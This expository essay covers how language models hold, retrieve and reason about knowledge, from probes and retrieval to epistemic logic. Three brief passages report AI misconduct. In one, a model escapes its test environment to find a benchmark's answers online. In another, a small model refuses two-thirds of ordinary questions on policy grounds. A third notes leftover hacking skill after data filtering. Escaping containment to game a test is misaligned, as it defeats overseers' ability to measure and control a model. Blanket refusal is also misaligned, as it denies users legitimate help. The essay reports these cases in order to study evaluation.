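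The choice of prompt can greatly affect test results. Meng and colleagues found that changing only the instructions moved Llama-3-8B's reliability score by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. In the same study, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67 percent of the questions on policy grounds, although they covered ordinary subjects such as science and trivia. A tester who counted these refusals as missing knowledge would have badly underestimated what the model knew.

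One response is to have a program search for the prompt that works best on a set of known facts. But the prompt it finds may supply some of the knowledge being tested. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports the objection that such methods can exploit regularities in the facts used for the search. For example, if most singers in the set recorded for Columbia, the program might settle on a prompt that makes the model answer "Columbia" more often. The score would rise even if the model had stored nothing about the singers.

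### Leaked test questions

A test with a thousand medical questions is useful only if its score indicates how the model would do on the thousands of questions the test leaves out. The score doesn't indicate this if the test's questions and answers were in the training text, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of questions in a field but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent. The model does have the memorized answers, but it would still get only about 60 percent of the field's other questions right.

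Outsiders can rarely measure this effect. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Meng and colleagues note that nobody can prove that a public test is absent from every developer's data. They rated 531 of their 867 answerable test questions as high-risk, based on signs such as how well known the subject is. These ratings don't show that any model had trained on a given question.

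Testers can keep their questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with part of AA-Omniscience. Private questions do not stop a model from looking up the answers to a public test while taking it. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from its test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

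### Knowledge that a model does not express

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what happens inside it. Each layer of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a small program that multiplies each of these numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. Researchers train the probe on statements already labelled true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with decoding brain scans, but notes that researchers can record every artificial neuron exactly, while each point in a scan averages hundreds of thousands of neurons.

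*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models store facts they don't express. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions on who married a person, who made a product, which label released a musician's work and who wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

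One measure of a model's knowledge, K, compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs. K is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the model's outputs or from a probe of its hidden state. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of about 76 percent. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "true" when asked | Probe's score |
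|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all three models and four types of question, the probe ranked answers better than any score based on the models' output. The probe's K was 40 percent higher on average, 57 percent higher for Gemma and 14 percent higher for Llama. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In some of these cases (9 percent of all questions), the probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly but practically never produce it.

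"Perfectly" refers only to the order of the answers. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" a probability of 8 percent and put even "Volvo Buses" below 50 percent, so a user who accepted only answers above 50 percent would have rejected all six. Luck may also explain some of the 9 percent. If a model produced only five different wrong answers, a random order would rank the right answer first in one case out of six.

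When the researchers let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but someone would have to know that answer already to add it.

### What does a probe show?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it seems to find in a model may come from those examples. A program that searches for the best prompt has the same problem. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training the probe on questions about separate facts, mostly ones the model could already answer. The probe could still have learned general patterns, such as what a record label's name usually looks like, but these wouldn't help much in choosing between two plausible names.

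*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to identify the right option and another to predict which option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model itself, and the second was often over 90 percent accurate. The hidden state therefore contains information about both the right answer and the answer the model will give. But the first probe was trained on the correct answers to similar questions, so its lead over the model probably overstates how much the model had stored.

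Calderon and colleagues, who include Gekhman, suggest instead that the right prompt might bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. In that case, the probe has found a recall failure rather than hidden knowledge. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) is more sceptical, giving the answer "Mostly Not" in its subtitle.

Some probes detect only whether a model will be able to answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden state, before it had generated a word, to separate questions it knew from questions it got wrong on all eight tries. Given one question of each kind, the probe ranked the known one higher 95 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 92 percent for Gemma-4-12B and 89 percent for Gemma-4-31B. Ranking by the question's length or its subject's popularity was right at most 60 percent of the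 time, so the probe was not relying on these alone. The probe was least accurate for the largest model, and if accuracy also falls with size in other models, probes will be less useful for the leading models, which are much larger.

Such a probe might still be detecting that a question is easy for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) controls for this by training one probe on the model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. If Qwen's hidden states predict Llama's right answers as well as Llama's own do, the probe has probably learned which questions are easy. If Llama's own hidden states predict them better, the probe has found something specific to Llama.

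A failed probe doesn't show that a fact is absent, since the model may store it in a form that the probe's weighted sum can't detect. Outsiders also can't run probes on models such as Claude or GPT-6, whose developers don't publish the weights.

### False medical text and normal scores

Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that a tiny share of false medical text in the training data made models more likely to repeat medical errors. But these models scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

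Suppose false text affects one medical topic in a thousand, and a test has 500 questions on topics chosen at random. The chance that the test misses all the affected topics is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If it includes one and the model gets that question wrong, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

A hospital that wants proof of a model's medical knowledge usually wants to know that the model has learned the accepted facts and has not also learned dangerous falsehoods. A high score on a general test is good evidence that it has learned the facts, provided it hadn't seen the questions in training, but even a perfect score can't rule out dangerous falsehoods. A test aimed at a particular falsehood could reveal it, but the tester would have to suspect it first.

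The other methods have the same weakness. A tool like OLMoTrace would find a match for the false claim because the claim is in the training text. A probe might also classify the claim as true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) warns that a model's biases and beliefs can pass into a probe trained on it. The developer could search the training data for false medical statements, but an outsider usually can't.

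### Leaving hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot AI tried to keep cybersecurity knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights in the autumn of 2026. It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. The company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

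Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so the effect of removing the material is unusually clear. Constantin reports that the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81 percent. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, but the released model was still far ahead of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

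Much of the model's hacking skill probably comes from learning general programming. A model that has learned how software works has also learned a lot about how it fails, and filtering out texts about hacking would not remove that knowledge. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had not set out to train the model to hack and traced the skill partly to security content scattered through general training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it probably kept what K3 had learned about security. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

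A developer's statement that it removed a subject from the training data is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding skill. Testing the skill directly is more informative. Britain's AI Security Institute did this on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three of them as a leading closed model from June 2026. This is good evidence that Kimi has the skill. If Kimi had failed, the institute could not have ruled out that it would succeed with a better prompt or more attempts. Even a real gap in a model's knowledge might not last once its weights are public, because anyone can then train it further.

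## Can documents, web search or questions to the user fill the gap?

A language model can often get a missing fact from outside its weights. With retrieval, a program finds documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This works very well for short questions about published facts, but much less well when the model has to report in detail what its sources contain. Retrieval can't supply facts that only the user knows.

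In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 reached 95.1 percent with thinking and web search. That leaves little room for a higher score, since about 3 percent of the test's own answers are probably faulty.

Google's FACTS benchmark has one part that models must answer from memory and another in which they may search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for three models from 2025.

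| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts contain different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of what search adds. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the three models is 46 points when they answer from memory and 11 points when they can search, so how much a model has memorized matters less when it can look things up.

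### How retrieval works

Many retrieval systems begin by splitting a collection of documents into passages of a few hundred words. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure of similarity between embeddings a and b is

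similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the question's were (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and one at (0, 1) would score 0.6. (All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing.) Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

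The system puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question. The model generates its answer using both the prompt and its weights. With web search, the model usually writes the search query itself, receives short extracts from the pages found, and may open some of those pages or search again.

Each step can fail. The right document may not exist. If it does, the search may rank it too low, because similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether a passage contains the answer. For example, a passage about a shop's Saturday hours is very similar to a question about its Sunday hours but doesn't answer it. The retrieved passages may also be relevant but leave out something the answer needs. In the last step, the model may misread the passages, ignore them, or mix them with something it recalls.

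### Knowing what to search for

Writing a search query also requires background knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. A model without this background knowledge might expand the acronym to "Multi Client Persistence" and search for that. It would then get pages about something else, and its answer could be wrong even though the search engine worked correctly.

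This example is an illustration, not a measured result. The model could avoid the error by searching for the three letters as the user typed them, but it would do so only if it were uncertain about its own expansion. The chatbots that made up meanings for "PGGB" showed no such uncertainty. Even a search for the letters alone returns several meanings, and choosing among them requires knowing what kind of work the user is doing.

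The same difficulty arises when nothing in the question looks unfamiliar. A model whose training data predates a change of prime minister may confidently name the previous one without searching, unless its developer has trained or instructed it to look up anything that may have changed. Retrieval is therefore more dependable when the system searches every time than when the model decides whether to search.

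### Enough information to answer

When a model given documents answers a question wrongly, the fault may lie in the documents or in how the model used them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Sufficient Context*. They define the context, meaning the text supplied with a question, as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given that text.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says only that he lives in Paris. That is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since nobody can take a train from Texas to France. The context doesn't need to state that last fact, so even judging whether a document is sufficient takes some common sense.

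The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro make these judgements, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. They then applied it to three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts and comes with 20 passages chosen by the test's designers. Those passages were still insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions.

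Splitting the questions in this way shows how much better retrieval could help. If s is the share of questions with sufficient context, then

accuracy = s × (accuracy with sufficient context) + (1 − s) × (accuracy with insufficient context)

On Musique, the context is sufficient for 44.6 percent of questions (s = 0.446). A hypothetical model that is right 70 percent of the time when the context is sufficient and 40 percent of the time when it isn't would have an overall accuracy of 0.446 × 70 + 0.554 × 40, or about 53 percent. A perfect search would raise this to 70 percent, and the remaining errors would come from the model rather than from missing context.

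Joren and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 27B, and all four gave wrong answers to some questions whose context was sufficient. On such questions, they usually hallucinated more often than they abstained. Some errors occurred because a model failed to combine several facts or do the arithmetic. In other cases, the source contradicted the test's official answer, so the model may have read the source correctly.

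With insufficient context, the leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time. They could recall many of the answers without any documents. Other questions were easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members. In some cases, the model combined information from the document with knowledge in its weights. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses, and the model supplied their television roles from its weights.

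A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues did better by considering both whether the context was sufficient and how confident the model said it was. Of the answers the models gave, the share that were right rose by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

Documents also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 percent, and GPT-4o's only from 34 to 31 percent. Much of this decline is appropriate, because a model that has been given the answer has no reason to abstain. The harm comes when the documents are on the right subject but lack the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may increase a model's confidence.

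These models date from 2024, and the leading ones have improved a lot since. Small models may still have the problem. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a calibration error of about 32 points in Llama 3 8B on questions that came with documents, and many of the model's wrong answers had confidence above 80 percent. Training that penalized confident errors reduced the calibration error by 31 percent on average across two models and three sets of questions.

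### When a document contradicts the model

A sufficient context can be false. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a system in use has no list of right answers to check its documents against. A web page that names the wrong founder of a company still counts as sufficient for the question of who founded the company.

When a model has stored the correct founder of an organization but retrieves a page that names someone else, it has to choose between its weights and the page. Always preferring the page would work for a recent election, where the model's information is out of date, but it would also lead the model to repeat hoaxes. If the model always preferred its weights, retrieval would be useless for facts that changed after the knowledge cutoff. Choosing well requires knowing whether this kind of fact changes, how old the page is and whether its publisher is reliable. This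 is more background knowledge, which the page may not contain.

Some researchers study conflicts between a document and what a model has stored by replacing a name in the document with a wrong one, or by having a model write a text that supports the wrong name. Such tests can show how easily a document overrides stored knowledge, but not which source a model should follow in general, because the researchers made the document false on purpose. On a test made of recent news, a model would do better by following the document, since its stored knowledge could be out of date.

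### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

*HalluHard* tests whether a model's sources support what it writes. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two responses, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Except in programming, the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

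A third model then checks the claims. It searches for the cited source, opens the full text, including PDF files, and judges whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. A typical failure is a claim that SimpleQA contains questions about "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the cited paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time, which its title alone does not reveal.

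The table shows the percentage of claims that failed. For programming, it shows the percentage of responses that used something nonexistent, such as an invented software package or function.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
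| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| **Average** | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It appeared to do harm in two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming, but the differences were two to three points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

Search was far better at preventing invented references than at preventing unsupported claims. For the questions on research papers, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5 percent of Opus's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. At least 45 percent of GPT-5.2's claims (51.6 − 6.4) therefore cited a real source that didn't support them, an error that users would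 miss if they only checked that the links worked.

Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model may then have to write about a paper's contents with only the abstract, which is a clear case of insufficient context. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. GPT may therefore have failed more often partly because it chose better sources that were harder to open.

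Outside programming, errors became more frequent as the conversation went on. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones. The model receives the whole conversation each time it responds, so it may rely on its own earlier mistake as it would on a document. In programming, the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

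These percentages include true statements with the wrong source, so they don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The questions were also meant to be hard. Half of those on research, for example, concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The automatic judge agreed with human readers on 88 percent of decisions about content, though two human readers agreed with each other on only 92.5 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these results appeared in February 2026, and a tool that opened PDFs would remove one cause of the hallucinations.

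### Legal research tools

In 2024 tests, retrieval did not eliminate hallucinations even in law, where statutes and court decisions are written down and publishers keep them in searchable databases. Magesh and colleagues tested retrieval tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers in the United States. Their study, *Hallucination-Free?* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025), found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, still gives that range as the current rate for legal AI tools, but products have changed too much since 2024 for it to be reliable.

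*HalluHard*, by Fan and colleagues, allows a newer, indirect comparison because 200 of its 250 legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues. With web search, the two general-purpose models failed on 33.0 and 35.6 percent of legal claims. These rates don't show that the models were worse than the older legal tools, because Fan and colleagues counted individual claims, added follow-up questions, and had the models search the open web instead of a publisher's database.

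Search helped less with law than with research papers or medical guidelines, possibly because legal texts are easy to misread in extracts. A judge may spend several pages setting out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a passage from the middle of a decision can state the opposite of the ruling. A lawyer knows how decisions are organized and looks for the ruling, but a system that retrieves only the passage most similar to the query may leave the ruling out.

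### What the patient knows and the model does not

No database contains the symptoms that somebody noticed this morning. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a study of how well people and models exchange such information. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

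The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

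The table shows how often a model named at least one relevant condition, first when it received the full scenario and then in conversation with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, fewer than 34.5 percent of the participants' answers included a relevant condition. On average, the share fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's answer.

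The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47 percent of the control group's would be. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

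Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have yielded 34 percent on average, so participants, who lacked the medical knowledge to choose, could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad.

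The participants were healthy people reading a description, and real patients may notice or report different things. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with the full scenario. But there was little room to improve on 95 percent for naming a condition, and most of the loss occurred elsewhere. Standard tests did little to predict that loss. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20 percent. When the researchers had another model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its results for individual scenarios did not predict those of real people.

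### Asking before answering

Doctors ask questions because a patient may not know that it matters whether a headache came on suddenly or over several hours. The models in Bean's study had most of the medical knowledge needed to choose such questions, but they made limited use of it. Participants gave incomplete information at the start of 16 conversations and mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of them, sometimes without being asked. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can know how to interpret an answer and still not ask the question.

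Asking has a cost as well, and a model that asked about everything would be tiresome to use. Let q be the probability that the missing fact would change the right answer, h the harm done by the wrong answer, and c the cost of the question to the user. Asking is worthwhile if

q × h > c

A question to the user can fill the gap if the user knows the missing fact and answers truthfully. For a headache that might be a bleed around the brain, a wrong guess could do so much harm that a question is worth asking even if the chance of guessing wrong is 1 percent. For a request to recommend a film, a guess is often better because the user can reject it.

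When there are only a few possibilities, the model can also answer for each of them. *Sufficient Context* includes the example of a question about what sport Mia plays, with a context that mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another from California who plays volleyball. Giving both answers is quicker than asking which Mia the user means. This doesn't work for a dinner recipe, because the guests could have any of many allergies.

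The way developers train and test models may discourage questions. An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that replied with a question would get no points. Liang and colleagues' scoring is a step towards rewarding such questions, but the gaps it taught a model to identify were fairly obvious. When someone asks for a nice recipe for Sunday, the question is complete, but nothing in it indicates that Anna can't eat nuts.

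### Rules that nobody wrote down

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, needs many facts of this kind when it works for an organization. A company can let it search the staff handbook, old emails and customer records, but some of what employees rely on is missing from these sources or recorded in a misleading way.

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices, and the company handbook says that payments under 5,000 euros need one manager's approval. The accounts staff also phone a supplier whenever its bank details change, because a fraudster once sent them false ones, but the handbook doesn't mention this. The agent receives an invoice for 3,000 euros with new bank details, finds the rule, gets the approval and pays. By Joren's definition, the agent had sufficient context, because the handbook supports a plausible answer to the question of what the payment requires.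 A check for missing information would have let the payment through. MYCIN's prescription for cholera went wrong in a similar way.

Terms with local meanings can also mislead an agent. If a firm's accountants use "MCP" for their monthly closing procedure, an agent that searches the web for the term will find many pages about Model Context Protocol. An agent that has learned more about software may be more confident in this wrong meaning.

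The company could try to write down its habits, but that would be slow, as it was for Cyc's staff. Asking employees may not reveal much, because people seldom think of a habit as a rule until someone breaks it. Records of past work are more promising. If the accounts team logged its calls, an agent comparing earlier changes of bank details might find that the team made a call before every payment. The agent could then ask whether the call is required. Employees could answer that much more easily than a request to list everything the agent should know.

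Where no such records exist, the rule may first come to light through a mistake. The company can limit the damage by having someone in accounts approve any payment that differs from earlier ones. The participants in Bean's study couldn't recognize the right diagnosis when a model suggested it, but an experienced accountant would probably notice the new bank details and call to check them, while a manager from another department who has only read the handbook might not.

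## How do engineers represent knowing, believing and not knowing?

If a program pays an invoice because it finds no rule against paying, it treats missing information as proof that no such rule exists. Whether that is safe depends on how complete its records are. Logicians and engineers developed ways to state such assumptions long before language models existed. They began with formal rules for what it means to know or believe something.

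### Possible worlds

The standard approach goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which treats information as ruling out possibilities. A possible world is one way things might be, described in as much detail as the problem requires. A person knows something if it is true in every possible world that their information does not rule out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates knowing and not knowing with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. She wants to feed her hens, but only if there is no dog outside. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The actual yard has a hen and no dog. The hen always clucks, so Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen. The dog never barks, so she can't tell the other two apart. Both contain a hen, so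 she knows there is one, but only one contains a dog, so she doesn't know whether it is safe to go out.

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p" and Bp for "the agent believes that p". Hintikka's definition is then

Kp is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows in w

The actual world is always compatible with what Zoe knows, so anything she knows must be true. But her beliefs can rule out the actual world, as when she wrongly believes that a neighbour has left a dog in the yard. The rules for belief therefore don't require beliefs to be true, only that an agent's beliefs not contradict one another. The table shows the usual rules for knowledge and belief, which *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares. The arrow means "if … then".

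| Rule | Knowledge | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Kp → p | no such rule |
| Consistency | follows from truth | Bp → not B(not p) |
| Positive introspection | Kp → K(Kp) | Bp → B(Bp) |
| Negative introspection | not Kp → K(not Kp) | not Bp → B(not Bp) |

### Ignorance that goes unnoticed

Philosophers still dispute positive introspection, the principle that someone who knows a fact also knows that they know it. Negative introspection, which requires anyone who doesn't know something to know that they don't, is much harder to accept for knowledge. Zoe meets this requirement because she can name both possibilities about the dog and knows she can't rule out either.

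One rule is that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. A friend who wrongly thinks the shop stays open until ten on Saturday breaks this rule. If he knew that he didn't know the closing time, he would presumably check. But he feels sure, so he turns up at nine and finds the door locked. If the rule held for real people, nobody would ever mistake a false belief for knowledge. A language model breaks the rule in the same way when it names last year's prime minister as the current one without searching the web.

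An agent may also lack the concepts it would need to notice a gap in its knowledge. MYCIN had no representation of death, so it could not represent that it lacked a rule about death from fluid loss. Standard epistemic logic omits this case because it assumes that its starting list of basic statements covers everything of interest. Logicians have since developed "awareness logics" for agents that have never thought of some statements.

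The version for belief is easier to satisfy. A program that stores its beliefs as a list can search the list, find no entry for p, and record that it doesn't believe p. A language model doesn't store its beliefs as a list, so it can't check for a missing belief this way.

### Knowing everything that follows

Hintikka's definition also makes every agent a perfect logician, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose Zoe knows p, and q follows logically from p. Then q is true in every world where p is true, including all the worlds her information leaves open, so she knows q too. For example, anyone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Zoe also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all possible worlds. A course page also called *Epistemic Logic* remarks that this rule about logical truths doesn't seem to hold for "any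 person but God".

In Bar-Hillel's example of the eight chairs, no machine of his time could draw the obvious inferences from their number. Hintikka's agents have the opposite problem, because they draw all such inferences instantly and without any computation. This is harmless if an engineer only wants to work out what a machine's data imply. It is a serious flaw in a description of what the machine will do, because drawing a conclusion takes time and the machine may never reach it.

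Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, examines three well-known attempts to repair the possible-worlds approach. Jago argues that Hintikka's two attempts fail. The third, by Max Cresswell, needs changes that turn it into a model of knowledge as a set of sentences, which many supporters of possible worlds wanted to avoid.

Some engineers started with sentences instead. Moore (1985) summarizes Kurt Konolige's deduction model in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. In this model, an agent has an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some of their consequences, but not necessarily all. An agent that can take only two steps of reasoning will miss a conclusion that needs three. The model is more realistic than Hintikka's definition, but the designer has to specify how each agent reasons, which Hintikka's definition did not require.

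### When a missing entry means "no"

Most databases list only what is true. An airline's database has an entry for each flight and the cities it connects, but no entries for flights that don't exist. This relies on the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) named in *On Closed World Data Bases*: a program treats a basic statement as false if it cannot derive it from the database. If the program finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, it concludes that the flight does not. Under the open-world assumption, it would treat the answer as unknown.

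One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and four entries recording who teaches whom. Somebody asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the program cannot name anyone, because no entry records that a teacher does not teach B. The designer could fix this by adding the eight missing negative facts, but in a large database these would far outnumber the positive ones. Under the closed-world assumption, the program names the two teachers who have no entry for B. Similarly, in the logic programming language Prolog, "not p" means that the program has failed to prove p.

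Reiter stressed that the assumption requires "no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject. If the school doesn't know whether a teacher has a particular student, it can't treat a missing entry as a "no". A flight timetable meets the condition because the airline decides which flights exist, so a flight missing from an up-to-date timetable isn't running.

A list of drug interactions can't be assumed complete, because drugs interact whether or not anyone has found out. Two thousand drugs make nearly two million pairs, and nobody has tested them all. A pair may be missing from the list because researchers tested it and found no interaction, or because nobody has tested it. A program that reports "no interaction" in both cases could get a patient killed. A safer database would distinguish pairs known to interact, pairs tested without finding an interaction, and untested pairs. Untested pairs would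 be by far the largest group, so the program would often have to answer "unknown".

The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a flight leaves from gate 4 or gate 5. The program can't derive that it leaves from gate 4 or that it leaves from gate 5, so it treats both claims as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database if no entry offers such alternatives, as in an ordinary timetable.

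### Inferring something from one's own ignorance

People make the closed-world assumption selectively. Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International in California, gave the example of his belief that he had no older brother. None of his parents had ever told him so. He believed it because, he wrote, "if I did have an older brother I would know about it". If p stands for "I have an older brother" and Lp for "I believe that p", the argument is

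1. p → Lp
2. not Lp
3. therefore, not p

Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge. He distinguished it from default reasoning, in which a person draws a likely conclusion from incomplete evidence. For example, Moore had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If most of its graduates were eldest sons, he could have concluded that he probably was one too. That conclusion could be false even if the premise were true, whereas the conclusion about the brother must be true if both of its premises are.

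The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the premises. If Moore's father had a son from an earlier relationship and never mentioned him, the first premise was false all along. The second premise depends on the agent correctly reporting what it believes, and it stops being true once the agent learns of a brother. New information can thus overturn the conclusion even though the reasoning was valid. Moore compared this with the sentence "I am hungry", which can be true for one speaker and false for another.

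Reiter's assumption in effect applies the first premise to every fact in a database, while Moore's logic lets a designer apply it only where it is reasonable. Doctors would probably know of a serious interaction between two drugs that millions of patients have taken together for decades, but they might not know of one between two rare drugs.

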